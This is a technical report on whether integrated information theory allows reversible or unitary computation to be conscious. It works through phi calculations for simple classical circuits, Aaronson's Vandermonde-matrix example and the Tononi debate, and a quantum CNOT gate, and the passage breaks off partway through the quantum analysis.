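# Integrated information theory and whether unitary quantum computation can be conscious

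## Reversible computation, integrated information and the claim at issue

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the parts of a conscious system must physically act on one another in feedback loops, and performing the right function is not enough. The theory's formulas imply how much consciousness a system has, and an ordinary computer can calculate this for small model systems.

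As long as nothing outside disturbs a quantum computer, its quantum state evolves unitarily. This means that every step has an exact inverse and the whole calculation could run backwards to its starting point. Some writers hold that no experience could accompany such a process, because experience requires something irreversible. Whether IIT supports them depends on the values its formulas give for reversible processes.

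### Gates that can and cannot run backwards

A logic gate takes bits as input and outputs bits. The AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, leaves its first bit unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1.

| Input | AND output | CNOT output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 |
| 01 | 0 | 01 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 |

A computation is logically reversible if each of its states has exactly one possible predecessor. An AND gate isn't reversible because three different inputs produce 0, so the input can't be recovered from that output. CNOT maps its four inputs to four different outputs, which makes it reversible, and applying it a second time restores the original bits.

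Any irreversible gate can be embedded in a reversible one. For example, the Toffoli gate has three bits and flips the third when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, which remain unchanged. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) point out in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that this embedding requires extra input and output bits.

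Why would anyone pay it? In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, tied lost information to heat. The microscopic laws of physics are themselves reversible, so a bit that disappears from a computer cannot disappear from the world. It passes into the surroundings and raises their entropy. The least heat that a machine at temperature T can release for each bit it erases is

Q = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, give that figure for the Szilard engine, an imaginary one-molecule engine that makes the trade in the other direction and turns one bit of information into work. Reilly and Lloyd put a modern transistor at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some thirty thousand times more. Landauer's bound is therefore a matter of principle and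 accounts for very little of the heat in a present-day chip.

Landauer himself thought that reversible computers were a dead end, because a machine that never deletes anything soon fills its memory. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, his younger colleague Charles Bennett found the way out in 1973. Bennett's procedure has three steps:

1. Run the calculation forwards with reversible gates. The memory now holds the input, the answer and all the intermediate results.
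2. Copy the answer into a blank register. This step is reversible too, since a CNOT whose second bit starts at 0 copies the first bit.
3. Run the first step backwards. The intermediate results go back to blanks, and only the input and the copied answer remain.

The third step is uncomputation, which doubles the running time. Bennett later reduced this time by using some extra memory. Oddly, a full record of the calculation exists halfway through and is gone at the end, although the machine has erased nothing.

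A machine can carry out a perfectly reversible calculation on hardware that dissipates heat the whole time. In 2022 Hannah Earley calculated that a reversible computer must still give off some heat, though less the more slowly it runs. Reilly and Lloyd explain that error correction adds to this heat because it needs a steady supply of blank bits and pushes noisy ones out into the environment, dissipating kT ln 2 for each. Anyone who argues that experience needs irreversibility therefore has to state whether the calculation or the hardware must be irreversible.

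### Qubits, entanglement and decoherence

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state has the form a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. When neither number is zero, the qubit is in a superposition of 0 and 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Unlike the probabilities for a hidden coin that is already heads or tails, a and b can reinforce or cancel each other in later steps. Quantum algorithms depend on this effect, called interference.

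Between measurements, an isolated system's state changes by a unitary operator U. By definition, U†U = 1, so applying U† restores the system's earlier state.

CNOT is unitary and works on qubits as well as bits. If the first qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the second starts in 0, the gate produces the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The pair now has a fully determined state, but each qubit taken alone is in a mixed state, with even odds of 0 and 1 and no interference between them. A second CNOT removes the entanglement and restores the first qubit's superposition.

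Now suppose the second qubit is a photon that flies out of the window. The interaction and the mathematics are the same, but nobody is going to catch the photon and apply the second gate. In this process, called decoherence, information about the first qubit spreads into the environment, and the qubit's interference is lost for all practical purposes. The evolution is still unitary if the photon is counted as part of the system.

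Decoherence also explains why quantum computers have to use reversible gates. When an AND gate discards information, that information goes into the environment, where it acts as a record of which alternative the computer was in. Reilly and Lloyd note that superpositions survive only if the logical operations are reversible.

In the textbook account, measuring a qubit collapses it into the state that the measurement found, a change that no unitary operator U could produce. Physicists disagree about whether collapse really happens. If it does, some events in nature have no inverse even in principle. If it does not, apparent collapse is decoherence as it appears to an observer who is entangled with the measured system.

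### From experience to a number

The current version of the theory is IIT 4.0. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from experience itself and list properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. For each property, or axiom, they infer a postulate about the physical substrate, the set of units that underlies the experience:

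- Existence: the units must have cause-effect power, so that something can change them and they can change something.
- Intrinsicality: the system must have this power over itself.
- Information: in its present state, the system must select one specific cause state and one specific effect state.
- Integration: it must do so as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts.
- Exclusion: it must do so as one definite set of units.
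- Composition: subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own within the system, and these must overlap to form a structure.

The authors hold that the postulates are jointly necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and that "no additional physical property is a necessary requirement". None of the postulates requires heat, entropy or decoherence, so irreversibility can matter to IIT only if it affects the quantities the theory calculates.

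Integrated information theory calculates its measures from a system's transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state the system could be in. One fills in the matrix by intervening on the system, setting it to each state in turn and observing what follows. If the system is deterministic, every row contains a single 1. If it is also logically reversible, every column does too. In its published version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* leaves no additional role for intrinsic physical properties or laws of nature, so two systems with the same matrix get the same analysis, whatever they are made of.

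The table works only if the system has finitely many states, updates in discrete steps, and has units that are independent of one another given the previous state. Entangled qubits violate the last condition, so Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, had to extend the formulas to apply them to quantum gates. Their extension covers the parts of a quantum system but not yet the whole system, and they leave open whether IIT and quantum mechanics are compatible.

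From the table one reads off two probability distributions. The effect repertoire gives the probabilities of the next states, given the present one. The cause repertoire gives the probabilities of the past states, which one obtains from Bayes' rule by treating all past states as equally likely beforehand. The question is then how far each distribution departs from chance. IIT's authors measure this with the intrinsic difference,

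ID(P, Q) = max p log₂(p/q),

where p is the probability of a state under the repertoire and q is its probability by chance. The familiar measure of this kind, relative entropy, adds up the terms for all the states. The intrinsic difference keeps only the largest term, because an experience is supposed to be one specific experience. The logarithm records how far the state's probability exceeds chance, and the factor p in front records how concentrated the system's power is on that one state. The unit is the ibit, a number of bits weighted by a probability. (On the cause side IIT 4.0 has a small variation. The factor in front is the probability of the past state given the present one, while the logarithm compares probabilities of the present state.)

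*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what raises the measure with an example of four binary units, which have sixteen joint states. Because the units are deterministic, the system specifies its effect with probability 1, against a chance level of 1/16, which gives log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. The present state has only one possible predecessor, so the cause side also comes to 4 ibits.

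In the second variant, one unit is noisy and enters the correct state with probability 0.6. The effect side falls to 0.6 × log₂(0.6 × 16), or about 1.96 ibits. In the third, all the units are deterministic again, but two of them have the same input-output function, so two different past states lead to the present one. Each past state has probability 1/2, and the chance level of the present state doubles to 1/8, so the cause side is 1/2 × log₂ 8 = 1.5 ibits. The effect side falls to 3 ibits.

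The defect in the third variant is degeneracy, IIT's term for several predecessors leading to one state. The AND gate has the same defect. Logical irreversibility therefore lowers the result of IIT's calculation. Marshall and colleagues conclude that high determinism and low degeneracy are necessary for a high degree of integration. These conditions are not sufficient, because a system can specify its past and future perfectly and still be a collection of separate parts.

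To test for that, one cuts the system up. A partition divides the units into parts and replaces some of the connections between the parts with noise. If s is the present state, s′ the effect state that the system selects, and p_θ the probability that remains after the partition θ, the loss on the effect side is

φₑ = p(s′|s) log₂ [p(s′|s) / p_θ(s′|s)],

with negative values set to zero. There is a matching formula for the cause side, and the smaller of the two counts. One then looks for the minimum partition, the cut that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could affect. The loss across that cut is the system's φ, or small phi. If some cut costs nothing, φ is zero.

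The cuts have a direction, so if one part of a system only sends signals to the rest, or only receives them, there is always a cut that makes no difference to the system. A circuit through which signals pass once, from input to output, therefore has a system φ of zero whether or not it is reversible. This can mislead anyone who tests IIT on logic gates. For system φ to be above zero, the units must be able to influence one another in a loop.

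Overlapping sets of units can all have positive φ, but under the exclusion postulate only the set with the highest φ counts as a conscious system. In a three-unit example from IIT 4.0, one pair of units has a φ of 0.17 ibits, all three units together have 0.13, and one unit of the pair alone has 0.04. Only the pair therefore counts as conscious, and the third unit is part of the background.

IIT selects among grains of description in the same way. A brain can be described by its neurons or its atoms, in milliseconds or in seconds, and only the description with the highest φ counts. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, see a serious problem in this. At some grains a system has memory, meaning that its next state depends on more than its present one, and then the transition probability matrix has no unique definition. Because IIT requires comparing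 all grains, one such grain leaves the result undefined. They argue that this happens with brains. If so, exact values are available only for idealised models, and what IIT implies about any actual machine is partly guesswork.

φ settles whether a set of units is a conscious system. The amount of consciousness is a different quantity, Φ or big phi. To get it, one takes the maximal system, works out the irreducible causes and effects of every subset of its units, works out how these overlap, and adds up all their φ values. A five-unit network in IIT 4.0 with a system φ of 1.1 ibits has 23 such causes and effects, 13,740 overlaps between them, and a Φ of 22.26. When one of its active units switches off, Φ declines somewhat. When something fixes that unit in the off position, so that it could not switch on, the conscious system shrinks to four units and Φ drops to 3.35. The unit is equally silent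 in both cases. IIT's quantities depend on what a system could do as well as on what it is doing.

IIT's scientific standing is in dispute. IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025) that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues published a response, as did Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth. Barrett and colleagues are more sympathetic to the theory, but they also insist that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system and that the measures used on brain data are proxies.

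### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a unitary process cannot be conscious can mean at least three things, and each needs its own argument.

On the first version, a process is accompanied by experience only if it decoheres irreversibly, meaning that records of it spread into the surroundings and cannot be recovered. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a condition of this kind. It concerns a system's relation to its surroundings, and is compatible with the view that the universe as a whole evolves unitarily, without collapse.

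The second version makes experience depend on collapse, as Roger Penrose's proposal does. It is much more demanding than the first, which is compatible with collapse never happening. If the second version is true and collapse never happens, nobody is conscious. Decoherence, however thorough, cannot substitute for collapse here because it leaves every alternative in place.

According to the third version, a unitary system has no integrated information (its φ is zero). Unlike the other two, this is a claim about IIT's formulas, and it could be true even if IIT is false as a theory of consciousness. It implies that a unitary computer has no experience only when combined with IIT. If the claim is false, it doesn't follow that unitary systems are conscious, even under IIT. A unitary system with positive φ could still fail to be conscious by IIT's standards if a larger or smaller set of units that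 overlaps with it, or a coarser description of the same units, had higher φ.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues do not include the third version among IIT's postulates, and Marshall and colleagues do not include it in their definition of φ. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham take unitary gates as their main case and treat the relation between IIT and quantum mechanics as undecided. The third version is therefore best treated as an inference that a reader might draw, without a named defender. φ measures how much worse a system would specify its own past and future if someone cut it in two. A reader might overlook this and suppose that a reversible process integrates no information because it creates no entropy and loses no information. The effect of the cut can be calculated, starting with a system of two bits.

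## Two reversible classical circuits with positive integrated information

The feedback dyad is a circuit of two bits, A and B, that swap values at every step. If A is 1 and B is 0, one step later A is 0 and B is 1, and after another step they return to their original values. McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) calculate the circuit's Φ by hand in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*. They chose it because the same circuit could run on qubits and enter a superposition, but their IIT 4.0 calculation requires only ordinary bits.

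The dyad's rule is a SWAP gate with its outputs wired back to its inputs. A second SWAP undoes the first, so the dyad follows the same rule backwards in time. The rule erases no information, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum on the heat it must release. If reversible processes had no integrated information, the dyad's would be zero.

### The dyad, step by step

In the dyad's transition probability matrix, the first digit of each state is A and the second is B.

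| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a single 1 in every row and every column, the dyad is both deterministic and reversible.

If the present state is 10, the next state is certain to be 01. Averaged over all four present states, the probability of 01 is 1/4, so the effect information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. The only possible previous state is also 01. Given that previous state, the present state had probability 1, compared with a chance level of 1/4, so the cause information is also 2 ibits. The other three states give the same values, which are the maximum for a pair of bits.

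If noise replaces the dyad's wire from B to A, B still receives A's value, but A becomes 0 or 1 at random. The probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Cutting both wires lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. IIT 4.0 selects the cut with the smallest loss per connection, and the two options tie at 1 ibit per connection. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, gives the dyad a cause-side φ of 2, the loss from cutting both wires. Every cut causes some loss, so φ is above zero however one breaks the tie. Neither bit has any φ by itself, since neither affects its own next state. By IIT 4.0's rules, the conscious system is the pair.

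To get from φ to Φ, one works out what each bit specifies. In state 10, A is 1. It follows that B was 1 a step ago and that B will be 1 a step from now. With noise in place of the connection, each of these would be a coin toss, so

φₑ(A) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 ibit,

and the cause side also comes to 1. IIT takes the smaller of the two, which is 1. A bit's irreducible cause and effect together form what IIT 4.0 calls a distinction. B, which is 0, supplies a second distinction: A was 0 and will be 0. This one is worth 1 ibit as well. The two bits taken jointly add nothing, because together they specify only what each of them specifies alone.

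Causes and effects that concern the same unit in the same state overlap, and IIT 4.0 counts each such overlap as a relation. A's cause is that B was 1 and its effect is that B will be 1. These overlap completely, which gives a relation worth 1 ibit. B's cause and effect overlap in the same way on A. There is no relation between the two distinctions, because one is about B and the other about A. The total is

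Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

McQueen and colleagues find the same value in all four states, including 00 and 11, where the dyad swaps two equal bits and so its state never changes.

Older versions of the theory also give the dyad a positive Φ, though the value differs. McQueen and colleagues report 2 for IIT 2.0. For IIT 3.0, their introduction gives 1 but a later section gives 2, and both passages cite the same earlier paper by McQueen and Tsuchiya. The later passage also gives each bit a φ of 1, so its 2 may be the sum of those two values. Griffith's cause-side value under the 2014 rules is also 2, but that is a φ, so it cannot settle the value of Φ. Both IIT 3.0 figures are positive, so the conflict affects only the amount of consciousness.

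### An irreversible pair for comparison

Suppose that both bits compute AND instead. State 11 then leads to itself, and the other three states all lead to 00.

A pair in state 00 has three possible pasts. The present state was certain given any of them, and its chance level is 3/4. Each past has a probability of only 1/3, so the cause information is

1/3 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.14 ibit,

against the dyad's 2. Cutting the pair in state 00 costs nothing. A bit that was 0 stays 0 whatever noise arrives from the other, so φ is zero.

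State 11, by contrast, has one possible past and a chance level of 1/4, which gives 2 ibits of cause information, and cutting the wires does exactly as much damage as in the dyad. An irreversible system can therefore match a reversible one when it is in a state with only one predecessor. These state-by-state figures were calculated for this report from the IIT 4.0 formulas and do not come from a paper, but they agree with the averages that Griffith published. If the starting state is random, the pair lands in 00 three times out of four, so the average cause information is 0.604 ibits and the average φ is 0.5, as in his table.

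There is a simpler way to compare the two pairs. Set a system to each of its states with equal probability and ask how many bits the starting state tells about the next one. This quantity is the system's effective information. For the AND pair the next state is 00 with probability 3/4 and 11 with probability 1/4, which gives

3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

The dyad's effective information is 2 bits, the maximum for two binary units. A system has maximal effective information if and only if it is reversible, meaning that each state has one successor and no two states share a successor.

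Griffith calculated these quantities for eighteen rules that two bits can follow, and the table shows six of those rules. The cause-side φ follows the 2023 rules, and the last column gives the measure he proposed.

| Rule | Reversible | Effective information (bits) | Average cause-side φ (ibits) | Griffith's cause-side synergy (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit copies the other (the dyad) | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
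| One bit copies the other, which takes the XOR of both | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each bit copies itself | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit copies itself, the other takes the XOR of both | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both bits take the XOR | no | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both bits take the AND | no | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.354 |

Of the four reversible rules, two have the highest φ in the table and two have zero φ. The rule with one self-copying bit and one XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1) is the CNOT gate applied repeatedly to the same two bits. The control bit affects the other bit but is not affected by it, so cutting the connection from the other bit to the control changes nothing, and φ is zero.

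Two bits that each copy themselves have no connections between them to cut, so the pair has a φ of zero, and therefore a Φ of zero, even though its rule is fully reversible. Reversibility alone doesn't make a system into a whole. Each bit is still conscious on its own under IIT 4.0, because the simplest conscious system in the theory is a single unit that determines its own next state, as McQueen and colleagues explain. The theory therefore implies that the pair has two minute experiences, one in each bit, while the dyad has one.

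### Two measures on which the dyad scores zero

Under IIT 4.0 as published, the dyad refutes the idea that reversible systems have no integrated information. But the formula has since been revised, and the dyad scores poorly under the revised version.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has alternatives. Their example is a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can discover this rule by setting the unit to 0 and then to 1, but a unit left alone in state 1 can only stay there. The older formulas gave such systems high values for specifying one state, regardless of whether other states were available.

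The revision adds a quantity called intrinsic differentiation. On the effect side it is

−log₂ p(s′|s),

where s is the present state and s′ the effect state that the system selects. On the cause side the formula is the same, with the probability of the selected past state given the present one. The new φ can be no larger than the smallest of these quantities. In the dyad both probabilities are 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and φ is zero.

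Mayner and colleagues present this as a point about determinism, but it also affects reversible systems. If each state has exactly one possible predecessor, the cause-side probability is always 1 and the cause-side differentiation is always 0. Under the revised formula, every reversible classical system therefore has a φ of exactly zero at the level of description where it is reversible, although some have positive φ under IIT 4.0.

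This result gives little support to the view that experience needs heat or lost information, because the AND pair loses information and its φ is also zero. The AND pair's next state is always certain, and the revised formula gives a positive φ only when there is uncertainty. Suppose that each bit of the dyad copies the other correctly nine times out of ten. The correct next state then has a probability of 0.81, and the differentiation is −log₂ 0.81, or about 0.30 ibits. The other quantities are all larger, so φ is also about 0.30 ibits. The revised theory therefore counts this slightly faulty dyad as conscious, but not a perfect one.

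The uncertainty can arise even if the underlying physics is reversible. Mayner and colleagues list randomness in the fundamental laws, outside disturbances, and coarse-graining as possible sources. When a description groups many detailed states together, the next group can be uncertain even though every detailed state has exactly one successor. Under such a description, a large reversible machine could have positive φ, as could a brain whose atoms followed reversible laws.

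Griffith is sceptical of the new requirement and sees no theoretical reason to exclude deterministic systems from consciousness. He objects instead that the dyad doesn't integrate anything, because information passes from A to B and from B to A, but no two pieces of it are ever combined. He asks the reader to imagine a brain made of two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth. He thinks this brain would not have a single, unified experience.

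He proposes replacing φ with synergy, the information that several sources give about a target jointly beyond what they give individually. XOR is the standard example because the two inputs together determine the output, though neither alone gives any information about it. On the cause side, the sources are the parts of the past state and the target is the whole present state. The dyad's synergy is zero because each past bit supplies a separate bit of the present state.

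The other three reversible rules in the table also have zero synergy, because the present state of a reversible system determines every past bit. Each past bit therefore accounts for a full bit of the present by itself, and these contributions add up to all the information there is, leaving none for the bits to supply jointly. On this measure, a system can integrate information only if it is irreversible.

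Maguire and colleagues had noticed this dependence in 2014, in an earlier formalisation by Griffith, and thought it a defect. In their abstract, which a reader quoted in the comments on Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, they objected that integration by loss would continually damage existing memories. They considered lossless integration a more natural model of consciousness. Intuitions about memory can thus lead to the opposite of the claim that experience needs irreversibility.

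Griffith's hemispheres example is a good reason to doubt that the dyad is a unified subject, but a weaker reason to adopt his measure. When he requires synergy on both the cause and effect sides, as IIT does with φ, every example system he tried scores zero, including the irreversible ones. He reports only the cause side because the full measure was too strict to be informative. He also accepts that nothing is conceptually wrong with how IIT defines irreducibility, by cutting units apart in space.

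### Multiplication by a Vandermonde matrix

The dyad's Φ is only 4, so a defender of IIT might dismiss it. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (May 2014), Aaronson looked for a simple system with an enormous Φ. His example multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix.

The numbers belong to a finite field. For a prime p, this is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. In the field with seven elements, 2 × 4 = 8 becomes 1. Row i of a Vandermonde matrix holds the powers 1, i, i² and so on, up to the power n − 1. With n = 3 and p = 7 the matrix is

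| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

where the last entry is 3² = 9, reduced to 2. Multiplying by this matrix evaluates a polynomial. The list (1, 0, 2) stands for 1 + 2t², whose values at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 9 and 19. Reduced modulo 7, these give the output (3, 2, 5).

The map is reversible. If two different lists gave the same output, they would stand for two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 that agree at n points. Their difference would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with n roots, which is impossible in a field. So every output has exactly one input, which interpolation recovers. In the example, 1 + 2t² is the only polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes those three values.

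Aaronson used his own simplified version of Φ, modelled on Tononi's earlier definitions. It applies the idea of effective information to a system whose n positions are split into two parts, A and B. One chooses the inputs in A at random, holds those in B fixed, and measures the entropy of the outputs in B. One then swaps the roles of A and B and adds the two entropies. Φ is this sum for the split at which it is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

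For p sufficiently larger than n, every square block that one can pick out of a Vandermonde matrix is invertible. (For the small matrix above, p = 7 is large enough.) Each part therefore influences the other as much as its size allows, and the sum is

Φ(A, B) = 2 min(|A|, |B|) log₂ p.

With three positions, the smaller part of any split has one member, so every split gives 2 log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits, out of the 8.4 bits the whole state can hold. This reversible system therefore has a definite, positive Φ.

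With more positions, every split has the same sum when divided by the size of the smaller part, so the definition doesn't select one. The undivided sums range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. Aaronson concluded that Φ was undefined for this matrix, but Φ is at least 2 log₂ p under any rule for breaking the tie.

To get a definite large value, he changed the matrix by taking the first n/2 rows and writing each of them twice. One split then clearly gives the minimum, Φ = (n/2) log₂ p, which is half of the system's storage capacity. He argued that with n around 10¹⁴, this would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. He called the change an "ironic little hack" because it raised Φ by reducing the integration that was intuitively going on.

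The change also destroys reversibility. A matrix with repeated rows has at most n/2 independent outputs, so a huge number of inputs produce each output. Aaronson's headline figure therefore applies to an irreversible map. For the invertible original with n = 10¹⁴, the guaranteed minimum integrated information is only about 93 bits (somewhat more, since p must be larger than n). This is still enough to show that a reversible circuit can have positive integrated information.

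Aaronson was clear that invertibility did not produce the large value. The identity matrix, which leaves every number unchanged, is also invertible, but its Φ is zero because it is a larger version of the two self-copying bits. The value is large because the blocks are invertible as well, so no part of the system is shielded from the rest.

He also anticipated the objection that the map runs once and halts, whereas IIT requires feedback. His remedy is to feed each output back in as the next input. With the invertible matrix, this produces a reversible system that must eventually return to its starting state, as the dyad does every two steps.

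IIT 4.0 agrees with him about such a system. No entry in the matrix is zero, so noise on even one connection makes the receiving number completely random. The probability of the correct next state then falls by a factor of at least p, so φ is at least log₂ p ibits for every cut. The same bound holds on the cause side. In the three-number example, φ is at least 2.8 ibits. A larger or smaller set of units might have a higher φ and exclude this one, but then that set would be conscious. The 2025 revision reduces φ to zero, as it does for the dyad, because the system is deterministic.

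A physical circuit would compute the matrix-vector product with many small gates, each connected to only a few others, and its Φ might be much lower than that of the abstract map. Aaronson replied to this objection that certain sparse networks, such as those behind low-density parity-check codes, also mix information thoroughly. He was confident that one could build such a system with a provably large Φ, but he did not construct one.

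### Tononi's grid

Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page reply within days. He complained in passing that Aaronson had not used IIT 3.0, but he accepted the main charge, agreeing that a large network of XOR gates with the right connections would be conscious. He added that a simpler system, a flat square grid of XOR gates, would be conscious too. IIT implies that such a grid is conscious but a single line of gates is not because, in Aaronson's terms, the grid's Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates, while the line's Φ stays small however long the line is.

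The concession was consistent with Tononi's published views. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had written that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness, while heaps of sand and purely feed-forward networks have none. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that the grid's integrated information is proportional to the square root of the number of gates even if every gate starts at 0 and nothing ever changes.

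Aaronson argues from paradigm cases. People learn what "hot" means from things like boiling water, so a new thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice would be broken. Similarly, he thinks "consciousness" gets its meaning from clear cases, such as awake humans, who are conscious, and rocks and error-correcting codes, which are not, so a theory that gets these cases wrong is about something else. Tononi replied that people had also been sure, from common sense, that the Sun goes round the Earth. He thinks a theory of consciousness should be judged by the facts about the brain.

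His chief example was the cerebellum. It has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but people who lose it remain conscious. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson asked how anyone knew that the cerebellum was unconscious, since it might have experiences it cannot report. He argued that anyone who rules this out by intuition can rule out the conscious grid in the same way.

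A commenter on Aaronson's blog defended Tononi here, and I think the defence is partly successful — 

at least on the question of where a person's own, reportable consciousness resides. Surgeons and patients can establish that the cerebellum contributes little to it, and IIT can pass or fail that test without anyone deciding whether the cerebellum has a hidden experience. But the test bears only on brains that report. It gives no independent support to what IIT implies about grids, which report nothing.

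Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem natural. He wrote that someone looking at a blank wall experiences a rich structure of countless places, each at some distance and in some direction from the others. In his view, something physical must specify all these relations, and a grid of connected units is well suited to do so. Aaronson replied that a rope seen from end to end also has a rich structure, with every point lying between others, yet a line of gates has no experience according to IIT.

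He also doubted whether IIT's postulates lead to any particular formula. If they did, he asked, why did the formula keep changing? The dyad's later history supports his doubt. Its Φ was 2 in one version, 1 or 2 in the next and 4 in the one after that, and the 2025 revision gives it a φ of zero, although its wiring hasn't changed.

The dispute over the grid is about whether IIT is believable and has little bearing on reversibility. If Aaronson is right, IIT is false and a positive Φ is no evidence that a reversible system has experiences, whereas if Tononi is right, some reversible systems have them. In either case, the 2023 formulas give the same value for a given invertible matrix.

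The grid itself, in which each gate outputs the XOR of its nearest neighbours, is not reversible, because two different starting states lead to the same next state. If every gate starts at 0, every gate stays at 0. If the gates on the main diagonal start at 1 and the rest start at 0, each gate directly beside the diagonal has exactly two neighbours at 1, which cancel, and every other gate has none, so the next state is also all 0s.

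Adding a rule to IIT that only irreversible systems can be conscious would exclude the dyad and the invertible Vandermonde matrix, but not the XOR grid or the matrix with repeated rows, the two systems that Aaronson found hardest to take seriously. Requiring the hardware to produce heat or decoherence would not help either, because every DVD player that runs an error-correcting code already produces both.

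## A two-qubit gate analysed with quantum integrated information

The dyad and Aaronson's matrix are reversible, but they run on classical values, and a transition probability matrix describes them completely. A quantum computer also passes through superpositions and entangled states, for which IIT 4.0 has no rules. In *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism*, Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) translated one of the theory's quantities into quantum terms, requiring the translation to agree with IIT 4.0 whenever a reversible gate acts on plain 0s and 1s.

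That quantity is the φ of a mechanism, a unit or group of units inside a larger system. Each bit of the dyad is a mechanism with a φ of 1 ibit. A mechanism can have positive φ even when signals pass through the gate only once, which would make the φ of the whole system zero. Results about gates therefore show whether unitary steps can have irreducible causes and effects, but not whether any quantum system is conscious.

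IIT requires a comparison between all levels of description, and at the finest level a brain is a quantum system like everything else. The comparison therefore needs a quantum φ, but the paper does not suggest that consciousness depends on quantum effects.

### Rules for qubits

In quantum integrated information, a density matrix replaces the probability distribution. For one qubit, it is a two-by-two table whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of 0 and 1 and whose other two entries show whether the alternatives can still interfere. The superposition |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 has 1/2 in all four entries, while a completely random qubit has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

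To find what some qubits specify about the next step, one keeps them in their present state, makes all the other qubits completely random, and applies the gate's operator U. The resulting state of the output qubits is the effect repertoire. The cause repertoire comes from the same procedure with U†, which takes the present state back to the previous one. Classical IIT needs Bayes' rule to calculate the cause repertoire, but the quantum version can use U† instead because the gate is unitary, a condition required for U† to be the inverse of U.

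A randomised qubit that feeds two outputs correlates them in a way that has nothing to do with the qubits under study. IIT 4.0 removes this correlation by calculating each output's probabilities separately and multiplying them. If the outputs are entangled, this would also destroy the entanglement that the gate produced. Albantakis and colleagues therefore treat qubits that are entangled with one another as a single unit, and multiply only across units.

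The intrinsic difference also needs a quantum form. One can write any density matrix ρ as a mixture of mutually exclusive states |i⟩ with probabilities pᵢ. If a second matrix σ mixes states |j⟩ with probabilities qⱼ, the quantum intrinsic difference is

QID(ρ, σ) = maxᵢ pᵢ (log₂ pᵢ − Σⱼ |⟨i|j⟩|² log₂ qⱼ).

The factor |⟨i|j⟩|² measures how much two states overlap. If ρ and σ mix the same states, the factor is 1 for matching states and 0 for the rest, and the formula reduces to the classical p log₂(p/q). Comparing a fully determined state of n qubits with a completely random one gives n ibits.

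The cuts, and the choice of the least damaging one, follow the classical procedure.

### The CNOT gate on four inputs

The CNOT gate has input qubits A and B and output qubits C and D. C is a copy of A, and D is the XOR of A and B, so the input 10 gives the output 11.

We first consider A alone. When B is random, C is still certain to be 1, whereas by chance its probability would be 1/2. This gives 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 ibit, and cutting A off from C removes all of it.

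B alone specifies nothing. When A is random, C and D are each random too. They agree when B is 0, because D then equals A, so the output is 00 or 11 with equal probability. The multiplication rule removes this correlation, which comes from A but would otherwise add 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 ibits to B.

Together, A and B determine the whole output. That output would have a probability of 1/4 by chance, so they specify 2 ibits. A alone accounts for half of this. If the connection from A to C stays intact and D receives noise, the correct output still has a probability of 1/2. The loss is 1 ibit, so the pair's φ is 1.

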